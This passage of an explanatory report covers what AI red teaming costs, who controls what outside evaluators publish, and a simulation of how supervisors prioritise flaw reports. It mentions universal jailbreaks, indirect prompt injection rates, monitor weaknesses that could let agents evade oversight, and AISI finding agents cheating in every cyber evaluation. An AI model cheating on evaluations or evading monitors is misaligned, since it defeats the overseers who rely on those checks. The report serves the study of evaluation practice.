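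Specialists also have to write new tests as models master the old ones. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and two OpenAI models solved it before the end of the year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyber skill, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen test material during training (contamination). It therefore built a replacement from 20 serious software vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. That test will probably need replacing too, once newer models have been trained on material about those vulnerabilities.

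### Comparison groups

In an uplift study, the organiser has to support participants who never use the model. The 2025 laboratory trial with beginners had about 23,900 hours of scheduled sessions, almost half of them for the group that had only the internet.

A trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate would need about 500 people and 78,000 scheduled hours. If participants earned $20 an hour, the most that Anthropic paid its crowdworkers, their time would cost $1.56 million. The organiser would also have to pay for the laboratory, materials and staff.

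OpenAI's 2024 trial measured written answers and took at most 500 hours of participants' time. Developers therefore have a financial reason to rely on written tests and expert opinion.

### Time before release

Testing can delay a product, and the delay may cost a developer more than the testers' fees. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in 2026 while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Most of that delay may have come from strengthening the safeguards rather than testing them.

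Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it difficult to add safeguards after a red-teaming exercise, and that some may skip this step because they are eager to release the product. A developer that fixes a flaw should then test again, which takes more time.

Such a retest doesn't always give a conclusive result before release. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

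### Harm to testers

Red teamers may spend days reading abuse, looking at disturbing pictures or imagining how to hurt people. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can make them less productive or harm their mental health, and that the danger is greater for people from marginalised groups. For example, a tester checking whether a model produces racist insults may have to read hundreds about people like herself. Organisers recruit testers from different backgrounds because they notice different faults, so the testers best able to recognise an insult may also be the most hurt by it.

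According to Ofcom, Anthropic has said that reading the prompts in its red teaming data, not just the model's answers, can cause offence and anxiety.

Ren and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in China and found that this work fell disproportionately on marginalised groups, particularly where organisations gave little support. They also cite research on the wider field of responsible AI, which found that managers often treated ethics work as a low-status chore and gave it to women or other underrepresented staff. One of the two women they interviewed said that it felt slightly uncomfortable when a male colleague presented pornographic material to the team, and much more normal when a woman did.

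Organisers can reduce the harm to testers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Snap and HackerOne blurred explicit images until a tester chose to see them, and Anthropic gave its testers online spaces where they could ask questions and talk about the work. These measures add to the cost of an exercise, but without them testers may be worse off for months afterwards.

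### Why findings take longer

AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks in the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart, and the time they needed rose fortyfold. The first jailbreak took 10 minutes because the expert could use a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. At $100 an hour, the experts' time would have cost about $17 for the first system and at least $700 for the second.

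A real attacker would also have to work harder, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. But longer searches have also made the evidence more expensive to gather. A developer that pays for 100 hours of expert time could get 600 searches that take 10 minutes each, but only 14 that take seven hours.

A search that finds nothing also becomes harder to interpret, because the time that was enough for one system may be much too short for the next. If the expert had stopped after five hours on the second system, she would have reported no universal jailbreak, even though one existed.

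AISI found much slower progress outside biology, and some recent systems still fell to simple, widely available attacks. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 is for cyber safeguards, so it isn't part of the same trend. AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Resistance depends mostly on how much the developer has invested in protecting the model, so an organiser can't use a model's capability to budget for a test.

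The effort needed for automated attacks has risen similarly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so an attacker would now need about 476 attempts per success on average, up from about 27. But OpenAI had trained Astra against automated attackers, so people or unfamiliar programs might succeed more often.

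### The cost per distinct valid finding

One way to compare exercises is to divide the whole cost by the number of different flaws that the judges accept:

Cost per distinct valid finding = (*F* + *H* × *w* + *A*) ÷ *D*

*F* is the fixed cost, which includes recruitment, facilities and preparation. *H* is the number of testing hours and *w* is the hourly rate. *A* is the cost of adjudication, and *D* is the number of valid findings left after the judges remove duplicates.

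In this hypothetical example, the pay rates are close to those reported for GPT-4's experts and Anthropic's crowdworkers, and all other numbers are invented. Specialists paid $100 an hour spend half an hour judging each submission.

| | Expert panel | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 10 people for 20 hours each | 500 people for 1 hour each |
| Fixed cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Testers' pay | $20,000 | $10,000 |
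| Submissions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost per submission before judging | $300 | $20 |
| Adjudication | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Valid submissions | 60 | 400 |
| Distinct valid findings | 40 | 100 |
| Cost per distinct valid finding | $875 | $700 |

Before judging, a crowd submission costs one-fifteenth as much as an expert submission. After the organiser pays the judges and removes invalid and duplicate reports, the crowd's findings are only 20% cheaper than the experts'.

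The result depends heavily on how long the judges take. If judging each report took about 44 minutes instead of 30, the crowd and the experts would cost the same per finding, and beyond that the experts would be cheaper. The crowd would have a much larger advantage on tasks where a program could check success, such as making a model reveal a hidden number.

Cost per finding is misleading when one rare, severe flaw matters more than all the others. Suppose one of the experts' 40 findings is an answer that could lead a nurse to give a fatal dose, while the crowd found only mild stereotypes and small factual errors. That answer counts as one finding, the same as a wrong date. If the experts had found nothing else, their cost per finding would have been $35,000, but a hospital might still consider the money well spent.

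A manager trying to minimise the cost per finding would also have a reason to send testers after flaws that are easy to find. If a careful search finds nothing, *D* is zero and the cost per finding is undefined, although the search may have provided useful evidence. The measure works best for comparing searches for flaws of similar severity in the same model. An organiser looking for rare catastrophes would do better to estimate the cost of having a good chance of finding one.

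### What automation makes cheaper

Automation has cut costs most in writing and repeating attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used attacker models to write a fixed set of difficult prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to create training data, which helped OpenAI check whether Astra could also resist attacks it had not been trained on. OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so experts don't have to repeat their old work.

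Programs have also improved since 2024, when they often repeated known attacks. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Future evaluations may therefore need fewer expert hours than AISI counted in 2025.

More attacks can raise the cost of judging, however. In the hypothetical example, having specialists judge 10,000 submissions would cost $500,000. The organiser would also need an automated judge, and people to check its work. Ofcom cites OpenAI research in which automated classifiers labelled content about as well as lightly trained moderators, but not as well as experienced ones. In a separate Ofcom study, one popular tool misidentified 87% of the real hate speech in a test set. Newer models are probably better judges, but a developer can't know how much better without paying people to check a sample.

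Testing AI agents adds reviewing work, because a score may not show how the agent achieved it. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so evaluators need to examine what the agent did. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps them follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely. Its optstop tool saves computing time by ending a test once further repetitions would add little precision.

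Reusable tests reduce the cost of red teaming, but OpenAI has to keep paying for new ones as models improve. It has retired two older sets of prompt injection tests because recent models passed almost all of them. It had already introduced harder tests based on real conversations after an earlier set became too easy.

People still have to decide which harms to look for, judge answers at the edge of specialist knowledge and investigate new kinds of product. Astra got a perfect benchmark score, but OpenAI also relied on expert-led assessments when it decided that the model had reached its highest cyber risk level. Practitioners may be slower to adopt automation than developers' reports suggest. Ren and colleagues asked 15 red teamers about automated tools, and 11 had high hopes for them but didn't rely on the available ones, which they considered poorly suited to their needs.

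### Who pays and what a small budget can buy

Developers pay for most red teaming, while taxpayers fund the state institutes and donors support nonprofits such as METR. Companies that build products on someone else's model may have to pay for testing again. Ofcom considers this retesting particularly important when the developer hasn't shared its full results. Some repetition is useful because a children's game and a bank's chatbot carry different risks, but a company may also spend money finding a flaw the developer already knows about.

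Ofcom thinks most firms, including small ones, can afford some useful red teaming, because one person can test for a few kinds of harm. Ahmad and colleagues' warning doesn't contradict this, because it concerns large campaigns with outside experts. A company could hire five specialists for 20 hours each at $100 an hour, for a total of $10,000. They could probably find common mistakes in a narrow product, such as a pharmacy chatbot that works in one language.

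The same budget would not be enough to show that a serious mistake is rare. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the chatbot fails less than once in 1,000 uses would take about 3,000 representative tests without a failure. A pharmacist who spent five minutes checking each answer would need 250 hours, at a cost of $25,000. A laboratory trial or a realistic simulated network would cost far more. A small outside group would also need the developer's cooperation to test a version without safeguards.

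Some tests are difficult regardless of budget. When Ofcom wrote its paper in 2024, British law made it a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse material, so companies risked prosecution if they directly tested whether a model would produce it.

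## Who decides what an expert report says in public

An outside evaluator may have dozens of findings, of which the public sees only a few. The developer usually has some say over which ones, because it supplies the model, the confidential information and sometimes the money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that outside evaluations of leading models typically happen only when the company opts in or pays for them.

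### From the evaluator's draft to the public page

Suppose an evaluator finds that a chatbot's fraud filter works in English but fails in Portuguese. The obstacles below are all real, although this example is invented.

The evaluator and the developer agree on the scope of the tests in advance. If they agree to test only in English, the evaluator will probably never discover a fault that appears only in other languages. A short deadline can also prevent the evaluator from finding faults. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

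Reuters has seen a contract that can prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Reuters report carried by The Indian Express). If a filter's design is confidential, the evaluator may be able to report that the filter failed but not why. Evaluators also have their own confidentiality rules. At METR, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

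The developer reads the draft and comments on it. These comments can improve the report, for example by pointing out that the evaluator tested an outdated version of a filter by mistake. But the developer may also ask for changes in emphasis, such as moving a problem found in Portuguese from the summary to page 40, where few people will see it.

The developer may redact particular words or passages. For example, it might remove the name of a language in which the filter has gaps, because fraudsters could use that information. Customers in Lisbon would then learn only that the filter has gaps "in some languages".

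The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, lists two ways to publish the results of outside tests. The evaluators can publish independently after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their text, or the company can summarise their main findings itself. A summary in the system card could reduce the Portuguese problem to a remark about "multilingual performance".

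Existing counts of what these documents omit, such as those by Reed and colleagues and by Kaur, mostly concern methods. Omitted findings are harder to count because only the evaluator and the developer have the full list.

A finding can appear too late to influence the release or warn the first customers. The head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Even a fast evaluator may still be writing its report when the product goes on sale.

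### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documents and some of its technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

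The researchers found several new weaknesses that could have helped agents avoid monitoring or get around security restrictions.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the work, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish no more than that and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations. Readers of the summary therefore have no good way to tell whether OpenAI removed a whole section or nothing.

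OpenAI told the evaluators, METR and Redwood, that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They had tested the system as it existed on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the pilot. By October, the public had a short description of that earlier system and OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the problems.

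According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, the evaluators wanted the pilot to show what deep access for outside researchers could look like, and said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. They never presented the pilot as a full public account. It seems to have worked well as a private security review, since two people found serious problems in three weeks and OpenAI reported fixing them, but it is much weaker as evidence that OpenAI's monitoring is now reliable.

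### Whether readers learn about redactions

METR's earlier work at OpenAI had more open terms. After METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, a reader asked what the published version left out. Lucas Sato of METR replied that it omitted details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered OpenAI's review reasonable for a report that METR had not intended as formal oversight.

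METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, in a separate project that summer. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. At OpenAI's suggestion, METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but they said it had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they chose to write and redact.

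Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose stricter terms. They list four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend publishing a detailed report at least every quarter and giving the evaluator control of the text. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. It would also have to publish a plan for acting on the recommendations it accepted.

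| Work | What the public can read | The developer's control | What evaluators can reveal about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | METR's report | Review before publication | What kinds of material are missing |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | METR and Redwood's report | Comments on drafts, and redaction of nonpublic information | The kinds of change made, and whether they affected the conclusions |
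| Monitoring pilot, October 2026 | A broad summary | Redaction of sensitive information | Nothing independently |
| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | A detailed report at least every quarter | A narrow right to redact sensitive information | Whether redactions matter to the conclusions |

Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, but much less reason to hide that they removed them. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed two passages, and neither affects our conclusions" would rarely help an attacker or a competitor, and readers would know from it how far to trust the rest of the report.

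### Good reasons to withhold a finding

Some findings are information hazards, which are true but could help someone do harm. An example is a way past a model's safeguards that the developer hasn't fixed yet. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that other companies' products may have the same weakness. One developer's fix may therefore not make publication safe.

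AI companies also fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' sources. The companies have discussed having staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues note that once a developer shares an incident report or board minutes, a court may be able to compel their disclosure.

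Some information that a developer wants to keep secret is also evidence for an evaluator's conclusions. For instance, a developer may want to hide how much computing power it used for a new model, but an evaluator might need that number to explain why she expects the model to be much more capable than the last one. A Reuters source familiar with past dealings with the companies said such cases lead to arguments and redactions.

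### The government's test of attack planning

Evaluators sometimes withhold a great deal even when no developer has asked them to. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy and spending for the US Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan a violent attack. Its investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid.

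All four chatbots triggered safeguards such as refusals, but investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience, and the GAO judged the resulting attack plans "largely viable". The report is dated 16 October but did not become public until 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO withheld the prompts and methods, and did not say which chatbot produced which results. Kevin Walsh, a director at the agency, described "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026).

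The GAO was right to withhold the prompts, because anyone could have reused them. It also had a statistical reason not to say which company's chatbot produced which results. It agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the chatbots, and many readers would still have treated the results as a ranking.

But the missing details make the danger hard to judge. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots gave any advantage over an internet search. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its investigation's scope. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what investigators had supplied or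 found elsewhere. The tests are good evidence that people could get past the safeguards on all four products, but they don't reliably show how much the chatbots would help an attacker.

OpenAI also took the requests behind 325 of the responses and ran them again on its newer GPT-6 Astra model. It reported that the newer model generally refused more often and gave safer answers. The GAO's report does not independently verify this. OpenAI could run the check because it had the requests, so a company under investigation knew more about the test than the public did.

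### Why evaluators may hold back

Payment creates the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the evaluation work that Anthropic funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A damaging report could cost Accenture both that funding and its joint business with Anthropic. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from governments or a common pool.

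An evaluator that refuses fees from AI companies still needs access to their models. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it has acknowledged that its free usage and its work with unreleased models "incentivize" it to keep relations cordial. Twelve of the 15 evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without permission because their developers publish the weights.

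METR has been fairly open about how this can affect its writing. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire, explains that METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader's comment on the report points to a footnote about the terms. According to the comment, a company could have left the exercise at any time without the public knowing, and METR set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but wants clearer standards for what future assessments disclose.

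Personal ties can also cause suspicion. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

A company's employees may have reasons to be cautious too. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for, in its words, violating policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, some employees may now hesitate to mention a problem to an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues had already warned that staff might censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

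None of this shows that an evaluator has suppressed an important finding. METR and Redwood have published several results that embarrassed OpenAI, and they have disclosed more about their conflicts of interest than most evaluators. But readers can't see what an evaluator left out, so they need to know who paid for the work, who provided access to the model and who approved the text.

### How companies respond to published findings

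A public finding may still change nothing. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and two co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

Most of these did not describe a credible hazard in an identifiable model or company. Casper and colleagues classified 211 that did, using the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard. They found that 179 of the 211 also met criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance. They then looked for a public response in which the company credited the finding and described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no such response in proportion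 to the risk.

Governments did not respond much more often. Casper and colleagues documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, or about 19%, and the action was binding in only one case.

The 86% figure may include warnings that companies acted on, because a developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced better safeguards without mentioning the evaluator, would count as having given no adequate response. For example, OpenAI's public comment on the monitoring pilot said the findings had "helped strengthen safeguards". The comment came too late for the study, but such a general remark would not meet the study's definition, even if OpenAI had fixed everything.

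The study also covers only published findings. Companies may respond more often to findings they receive in private, since they can fix the problem without admitting to it, or less often, because nobody outside is watching. Outsiders would need access to the private reports to find out.

The study still makes a strong case for developers to say when they have acted on a finding and let the evaluator check. Casper and colleagues favour formal rules on response, verification and follow-up, like those in the food, drug and transport industries. Casper also co-wrote the proposal for embedded assessments, so the view was not new to him, but the recommendation would be sensible even if the true rate of inaction were far lower than 86%.

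### Researchers without a contract

A researcher who tests a public chatbot without an agreement with its developer doesn't have to show the developer a draft. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. After the GAO's tests, for example, one company suspended an investigator's account. The suspension may have been a safeguard working as it should, and it did the GAO little harm because the tests had ended, but a doctoral student who lost her account halfway through a study might have to abandon the work.

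In their summary of a 2025 paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy, Longpre and Appel write that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one of several affected companies. Part of the problem is that a company's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading of those terms could cover ordinary research. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's published rules for testing.

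They also propose a standard flaw report. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy the flaw violates. If the flaw is a bad answer, the researcher would ideally add how often it occurs. A central office would then pass the report to everyone affected, including companies that have built products on the model.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned part of this plan into a working system. They first compared 12 existing channels for reporting flaws, run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and even experienced AI researchers often didn't know which one to use.

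They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some were red teamers, who tested the new form by reporting real flaws they had found. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. A developer may need to know, for example, whether someone used Claude on Claude's own website or inside another company's product.

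A researcher filing a report through FLARE-AI first answers a few questions and then sees only the fields that apply. Six fields are compulsory. Researchers can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases, or download it and decide for themselves what to do with it. They can also report anonymously.

This gives researchers more control over who hears about a flaw. It should also reduce duplicated work, especially when the same flaw affects several companies' models. But even with a better form, no one has to read the report, fix the problem or refrain from suing.

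### The rules on outside evaluation

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal from a large group of researchers, argues that outsiders still lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and the food supply. Several governments have begun to write rules, but few of the rules cover who controls publication.

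The European Union's AI Act does not require outside evaluation, but a voluntary code of practice accompanies it. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code's safety chapter agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test those models. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that the code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word.

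Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to audit independently whether they comply. The audit is the firmest of these requirements, but an auditor could find that a company had followed its framework without the auditor testing whether the model was dangerous.

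California's SB-53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to state, when they release a new leading model, how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to use any. Developers may redact the documents they publish under the law to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why. The public summary of the OpenAI pilot gave readers less than this.

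The one-page White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, though President Trump has called it "morally binding". It promises independent reviews but does not explain how they should work.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

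Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms would be clearly better than those of the monitoring pilot.

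**Evaluators' own standards.** Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum operating conditions. It includes questions about the circumstances of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest, and the public learned from SecureBio's answers that SecureBio had only four days to test Astra. More than 100 AI researchers called for stronger conditions in an open letter on 18 September, which later passed 200 signatories. They want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess and to accept no payment that depends on the result. Accenture, whose appointment Anthropic announced on the same day as the letter, appears to fail the condition on other business.

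## Whether favouring expert reports narrows what is found later

Supervisors, such as regulators, company ethics boards or industry consortia, receive reports of flaws in AI models and decide which to investigate. Cebrian and colleagues argue that these decisions also influence what people report in future. A supervisor that always takes the gravest reports first will mostly deal with experts, because experts tend to report the gravest risks. Users and crowd testers whose reports go unread may stop sending them, and the supervisor will then hear less about the problems they notice.

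The argument matters only if there are more reports than the supervisor can investigate. Cebrian and colleagues expect this because the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 by late 2023. Their worst-case forecast is over 2,500 a month by 2030, and their best case is a decline. However, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the monitor gets its incidents from the news media. Some of the growth may therefore come from journalists writing more about AI. Cebrian and colleagues also note that European data protection authorities have had trouble keeping up with complaints. That makes a backlog plausible, but it doesn't show that a backlog stops people from complaining.

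### The simulated reports

Cebrian and colleagues built a computer simulation in which community members, crowd testers and experts send reports to one supervisor. Each report has a review cost, meaning the time, expertise and computing power needed to deal with it. Its accessibility, *a*, measures from 0 to 1 how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. Its potential damage, *d*, measures how bad the consequences would be.

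The simulation draws these values at random from a different distribution for each source. The following table gives the averages that the published settings imply.

| | Community | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Review cost per report | 5.1 | 8.8 | 25.7 |
| Review cost of all reports in a month | 127 | 106 | 128 |
| Accessibility | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Potential damage | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |

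The effort needed to review a report follows a log-normal distribution, in which most reports take fairly little effort and a few take a great deal. Its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the effort. For expert reports, μ is 3.0 and σ is 0.7, so the mean is e^3.245, or about 25.7. Experts send 12% of the reports, but at that mean their reports would take up about 35% of the total effort if the supervisor reviewed everything.

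Damage follows a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few very large ones. The table is based on the assumption that this is a common version that starts at zero, whose mean is the scale divided by one less than the shape. For experts, the scale is 500 and the shape is 1.5, so the mean is 1,000.

The supervisor gives each report a priority score:

*p* = ln(1 + *a* × *d*)

A typical community report in the simulation describes a problem that is easy to encounter (*a* = 0.74) but does little damage (*d* = 26), and it scores about 3.0. A typical expert report has an accessibility of 0.26 and a damage of 294, and it scores about 4.4. The formula doesn't include the reporter's identity, so expert reports score higher only because the simulation assigns them much more damage.

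### Four ways of choosing reports

Each run covers 15 months. During the first three, the supervisor observes how much work arrives. After that, its monthly capacity is half that amount, or about 181 units. Reviewing every expert report would use 71% of this capacity and leave enough for roughly ten of the 25 community reports.

Cebrian and colleagues compared four policies: taking reports in order of arrival, choosing at random, taking the highest priorities first, and balancing priority against variety in the types of risk. They simulated each policy 100 times. The last column of this table shows the mean damage divided by the mean cost.

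| Policy | Mean damage per reviewed report | Mean review cost | Damage addressed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.60 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.17 | 25 |
| Highest priority | 559 | 11.18 | 50 |
| Priority and variety | 458 | 9.67 | 47 |

Reviewing reports by priority instead of in order of arrival tripled the mean damage addressed per report. The reports selected this way also took more effort to review, so the supervisor could review only about 16 a month instead of 21. Per unit of effort, ranking by priority addressed about 2.4 times as much damage as order of arrival. The policy that included variety addressed nearly as much damage as ranking by priority for the same effort.

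The averages depend heavily on a few extreme reports. Under the priority policy, nine out of ten reviewed reports had a damage value below about 1,029, but the top 1% were above 6,212. Neither order of arrival nor random choice takes damage into account, so the difference between their averages, 181 and 205, is probably due to chance.

Both priority policies increased the share of expert and crowd reports that were reviewed. Cebrian and colleagues call the increase "slight" in the single run they describe in detail. The narrowing they warn about therefore depends mostly on how reporters react.

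### How reporters react in the simulation

Each source has an incentive level, *I*, which changes every month:

new *I* = *I* + *γ* × (*π* − *β*) × *I*

Here *π* is the share of the source's reports that the supervisor processes, *β* is the share that reporters expect it to process, and *γ* sets how quickly they react. The level can't fall below 0.5 or rise above 1.5.

Cebrian and colleagues give no values for *γ* or *β*, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose *γ* is 0.2 and reporters expect the supervisor to process half of their reports, but it actually processes 80% of expert reports and 30% of community reports. Both groups start at 1.

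- For experts, the new level is 1 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) × 1 = 1.06.
- For the community, it is 1 + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.96.

If the number of reports follows the incentive level, experts will send 5.3 reports the next month instead of 5, and the community 24 instead of 25. If the processing rates stayed the same, experts would reach their upper limit after seven months and the community would reach its lower limit after 17. The supervisor would then receive 7.5 expert reports and 12.5 community reports a month.

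A separate equation covers how often each type of risk occurs. Each processed report about a risk lowers its occurrence rate, and the rate also rises by a fixed amount every month. Suppose each report lowers the rate by 0.02 and the monthly rise is 0.06, again invented values. The supervisor then has to process three reports a month about a risk to keep its rate steady. If the supervisor processed five reports on security and one on user experience in a month, the rate for security would fall from 1.00 to 0.96 and the rate for user experience would rise from 1.00 to 1.04.

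In the published results, expert incentives rise while community and crowd incentives fall. Security risks and alignment risks (the danger that an AI system pursues goals people don't want) become less common, while problems with user experience and content moderation return.

### Conclusions that follow from the assumptions

Cebrian and colleagues set in advance how likely each source was to report different kinds of risk. A community report has a 30% chance of being about user experience, and an expert report has a 20% chance of being about alignment. Experts in the simulation are more likely to report technical and long-term risks, so a supervisor that favours them will receive relatively fewer reports of everyday problems. Real experts can report everyday problems too, as the linguists and sociologists in Singapore's bias challenge did. The simulation can show what would follow if experts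 and users tended to notice different things, but it provides no evidence that they do.

The reporting rates and damage values are also judgements, which Cebrian and colleagues chose to resemble earlier studies qualitatively and did not fit to a supervisor's records. Experts can also overestimate danger. Before the 2025 laboratory trial, specialists and forecasters expected far more beginners to succeed than actually did. A supervisor that accepted such estimates would rank some expert reports too high.

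The feedback is sensitive to *β*. If reporters expected the supervisor to process only 25% of their reports, the community in the example would be pleased with 30%, and its incentive would rise by 1% a month instead of falling by 4%. Nothing in the equation returns incentives to normal, so any constant gap between what reporters expect and what they get eventually pushes incentives to a limit.

Some pressures would work in the other direction. At 7.5 reports a month, experts would send about 193 units of work to a supervisor that can handle 181. It would have to turn away some reports, which should discourage experts too. If user experience problems became more common, more users would have reason to complain. However, the published equations don't link how often a risk occurs to how often people report it.

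The risk equation gives every report the same weight, so three reports of clumsy wording reduce a risk as much as three reports of dangerous medical advice. Handling reports in order of arrival gets through about 21 a month, while the priority policy gets through about 16, so the equation implies that order of arrival would usually reduce total risk more. This conflicts with the case for handling serious reports first.

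### A mismatch in the selection rule

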